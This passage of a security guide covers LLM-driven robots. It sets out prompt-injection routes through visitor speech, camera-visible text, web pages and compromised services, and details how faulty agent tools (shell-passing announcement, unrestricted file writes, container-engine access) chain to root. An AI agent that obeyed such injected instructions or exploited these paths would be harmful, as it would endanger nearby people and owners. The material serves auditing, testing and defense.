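They start with a diagram of how data moves between the parts. They then draw two trust boundaries, lines that separate parts of the system under its owners' protection from everything else. One surrounds the edge server and the other surrounds the robot. Data crosses these boundaries at six main points, where the system exchanges information with:

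- the user
- the cloud model
- an external camera
- outside information services
- the robot, over a wireless link from the edge server
- the robot's physical surroundings

The analysis applies STRIDE at each crossing. STRIDE is a standard checklist of six threats: false identities, tampering, untraceable actions, information leaks, denial of service and privilege escalation. The analysis also traces three attacks across several crossings.

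| Where the attack starts | How it reaches the robot | Weakness it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A user's instruction | The model produces an unsafe plan, and the edge server sends it to the robot | No independent check that the plan is safe |
| Text or an image in front of the external camera | Vision software describes the scene, and the model treats the description as an instruction | A picture can become an order |
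| A compromised information service | The cloud model consults the service while planning and follows instructions in its reply | The edge server can't see this exchange |

The attack through an information service affects how a builder lists inputs, because a record of the agent's queries won't include pages that the model looked up from the provider's own servers. The builder has to find out whether the provider's model can use tools of its own and, if it can, either turn them off or add their sources to the graph.

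All three attacks end in unsafe movement, and none gains root access. Nagaraja and colleagues list most of what a path to root would need, including input that runs operating-system commands on the edge server, a model reply that exploits the program reading it, a flaw in the robot's ROS interface, and altered firmware. But they don't connect these into a chain.

Part of the reason is probably where the paper draws its boundaries. It treats everything on the edge server as one zone under common administration, so its diagram has no line between the agent's account and root. An auditor looking for privilege escalation should draw a boundary around each account as well as each computer. The paper also leaves out tampered models and groups of robots, which an auditor may need to add. Its analysis is based on published attacks, and it leaves tests on a physical robot to future work.

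### Nine paths on one robot

Suppose a museum has a guide robot with one main computer. The robot's agent has three faulty tools and takes three untrusted inputs: visitors' speech, text in the camera's view, and web pages about the exhibits.

| Tool | Fault | How an attacker reaches root | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Passes the model's text to a shell | The tool's account has administrator rights through sudo, without a password | Start the speech program without a shell, and remove the sudo rights |
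| Save a tour route | Lets the model choose where to write a file | A root service loads scripts from a folder the tool can write to | Have the tool choose the file name, and deny it access to the scripts folder |
| Calculator | Runs Python code in a container | The container controls the container engine, which runs as root | Remove the container's access to the engine |

All three inputs reach the same model, which can call all three tools. An attacker can therefore combine any input with any tool, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 paths to root. For example, an attacker could use a poster to make the model call the calculator, or a web page to make it call the announcement tool.

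Repairing the announcement tool removes three paths and leaves six. Then repairing the route tool leaves three, and repairing the calculator leaves none. An attacker needs only one path, so removing a third of them does not make the robot a third safer. If the calculator is the easiest tool to exploit, repairing only the other two may make almost no difference.

The museum could also move the agent and its tools to a separate computer. The main computer would accept only typed goals from it, such as the name of a tour stop. This would cut all nine paths to root on the main computer, even before anyone repairs a tool. An attacker could still gain root on the agent's computer, so the tools would still need repairing.

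*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) formally analyzes the same kind of choice for attacks that spread damage across many agents, using minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of conditions a defender can remove to block every path. A reliable authorization check outside the agent can block every path by itself, but without one the defender has to block a whole group of paths together. On the museum robot, the boundary between the computers is a cut set with one member, and the three tools are a cut set with three.

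Finding the least disruptive cut can be difficult on a large system. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly, and that designers may not be able to list every dangerous chain in advance. The museum robot is small enough for the computing difficulty not to matter, but the risk of missing a chain is a good reason to prefer the separate computer. Its boundary blocks even undiscovered paths that pass through it, while repairing tools blocks only the paths the auditor has found.

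Some escalation paths to the main computer could remain. A Bluetooth flaw like UniPwn on that computer could let an attacker bypass the agent altogether, and its program for receiving goals could also have a flaw. If a technician later set the agent's computer to copy saved routes into the main computer's scripts folder, an attacker could again reach root through the route tool from any of the three inputs.

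### Why trials alone can't certify a robot

Hiring people to attack the robot can reveal faults, but if they all fail, that does not prove the robot is safe.

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and all fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1% or lower.

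Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on an event's probability at 3/*n* after *n* attempts without one. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* offers a formula for other levels of confidence. At 99% confidence, the limit after 300 failed attempts is about 1.5%.

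A 1% success rate is too high for a robot that strangers can approach all day. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, whether the attempts come from one visitor or 200. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

*NetInjectBench* (2026) properly reports a result with no observed failures. It tested agents that manage computer networks, and a policy check outside the model allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios. It uses a slightly more cautious formula to give an upper limit of 1.58% on the rate of unsafe actions, and presents this as an estimate for the attacks it tested.

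The calculation also assumes independent attempts. Repeating one sentence 300 times, as in Dorzhiev's tests, is closer to a single trial. Varied attempts can quickly raise the attacker's chance of success, though. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured injections on a small open model and estimated that an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 99.6% of the time. A warning in the model's instructions lowered this only to 99.4%. If the attacker kept resending the same prompt, the estimate was 93.6%. A stronger model should resist more attempts, but the attacker can also try more times.

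Real attackers also learn from failure, which a fixed list of test prompts doesn't capture. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that a program revised after seeing the results. On one small model, the most successful fixed attack against each defense had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful revised attack.

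Human attackers can outperform automated ones, but they may need many attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected group of defenses and scenarios, while human attackers as a group succeeded every time. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest to attack an email assistant, teams that eventually succeeded had first failed an average of 89 to 506 times, depending on the defense. A tester who stopped after 50 attempts could easily have reported that the defense worked.

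Checks outside the model do much better in such tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations with more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from models. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, so the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on that attacker's success rate at about one in 5,000. Auditors also have reason to trust such a filter because they can read its code and work out which outputs it will accept.

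An auditor can also replace the model with a small program that makes any tool call the auditor chooses, including calls with the wrong type of value, forbidden destinations and file paths. This shows what an attacker could do after a successful injection. The auditor should also run test code under the agent's account and try to bypass the validator, since an attacker might do the same. These tests can still miss a flaw, but their results don't depend on how well a particular model resists injection.

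The auditor also has to look for the right effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* addresses how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before reporting that they found none. An auditor who only watches the robot move would miss a file planted to run at the next restart. After each test, the auditor should check the host for new files, accounts, programs and network connections.

### Evidence to ask for

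Someone buying a robot, or approving one for use around people, may not be able to draw the whole graph of escalation paths, but they can still ask the builder for evidence about the parts that most often lead to root access.

| Evidence | What it should show | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The account, extra rights and sudo access of every running program | The agent, a tool server or a chat service runs as root |
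| Writable paths | Every file and folder that the agent's and tools' accounts can change | Root runs or loads something from one of them |
| Open services | Every program that accepts network, Bluetooth or local connections, and how it checks the sender | A debugging service or rosbridge accepts anyone |
| Refused calls | Forbidden calls that the auditor made from the agent's account, with each refusal | A call goes through, or a refusal doesn't appear in the log |
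| Off-robot logs | Tool calls, decisions and logins stored on another computer | The robot can edit or delete old entries |

Auditors should check the actual robot for open services, because developers sometimes leave them running by mistake. In a later assessment of three consumer robots, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a debugging service on a Hookii lawnmower that gave anyone on the local network root access without a password.

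When testing whether the validator refuses forbidden calls, the auditor should also send some permitted calls as a control. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether the validator is applying its rules or is broken and rejecting everything.

Logs have to leave the robot because an attacker with root can delete local ones. Nagaraja and colleagues found that no component in their design kept logs that would reveal tampering. After an accident, the robot's owners couldn't tell whether an operator, the model, a sensor or someone on the network had caused its movement. A separate logging computer can accept new entries without letting the robot alter old ones. An attacker with root could then send false entries or stop sending them, but couldn't erase the record of earlier calls that might show how they got in.

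Software can collect some of this evidence. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for dangerous tool code, sudo without a password, overly broad file access and missing sandboxes. It found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities in the paper's own test set, with six false alarms. But it works mainly on Python and doesn't follow data from one function to another, so it would probably miss a path like the G1's.

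*AgentLens* compared its method with this scanner on two products. In one, the scanner's reports led to no confirmed vulnerabilities, while AgentLens found 11. In the other, the counts were three and eight. AgentLens's developers ran the comparison, so the exact numbers warrant some caution, but a clean scan isn't enough to approve a robot.

A new tool, a changed account or a software update can open a new escalation path after an audit, so the builder should repeat the affected checks after each change.

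### Recovering after an attacker gains root

An owner can't trust a robot's own checks after an attacker has had root, because the attacker may have altered the programs that run them. Deleting a suspicious file or changing one password isn't enough.

The owner should first stop the robot safely and disconnect it from every network. Switching off the Wi-Fi may not be enough to disconnect it. The Hookii lawnmower, for example, also had a cellular modem, which the owner's local network couldn't control. Before erasing anything, the owner should copy the robot's storage for investigators and save the logs stored outside the robot.

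The next step is to erase the storage and reinstall the system from trusted media. The owner should download the system on a clean computer and check the maker's digital signature. A factory reset may not be safe, because it can restore the system from files on the same disk, and the attacker could have changed those files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists offline recovery, protected separately from the agents, among the measures that can keep local damage from becoming permanent, so a backup that the robot can overwrite wouldn't qualify.

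Maps and settings are usually safe to restore after a check, but scripts, skills and model adapters should come from their original sources. Deleting the agent's memory is safer than trying to clean it.

The owner should then replace every key and password the robot stored or could use. These include Wi-Fi passwords, login keys for other computers, credentials for the model provider account and the robot's SROS 2 identities. Replacing a key helps only if other systems stop accepting the old one. SROS 2 may not offer an automatic way to revoke certificates, so the surest method is to create a new certificate authority and issue new identities to every robot that trusted the old one.

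Sometimes only the manufacturer can replace a robot's credentials. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found the same message-service credentials on every Hookii lawnmower. With these and a default administrator password on the company's server, they could see 267 connected robots and send commands to any of them. Reinstalling a lawnmower's software would have restored the same credentials.

Reinstalling the host doesn't replace the firmware in the motor controllers, which the attacker may also have changed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that a powered exoskeleton's firmware updates were unsigned and protected only by a checksum. A checksum can catch accidental damage, but an attacker can calculate a new one for altered firmware. Checking the controller's version number can't rule out tampering either, because altered firmware can report any number. A technician should reload the firmware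 through a direct connection that doesn't depend on the existing firmware, or replace the controller, then test its speed limits and emergency stop before people go near the robot.

The owner should also check nearby robots and any computer the compromised robot could log in to. Laflamme got one G1 to attack another automatically, so a cleaned robot could soon be reinfected by a neighbor. If several robots share a key or a flaw, the owner should disconnect all of them until the investigation ends.

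The builder needs to find and block the path the attacker used before reconnecting the robot. The trusted installation media may contain the same flaw, in which case the attacker could repeat the attack as soon as the robot is back online.
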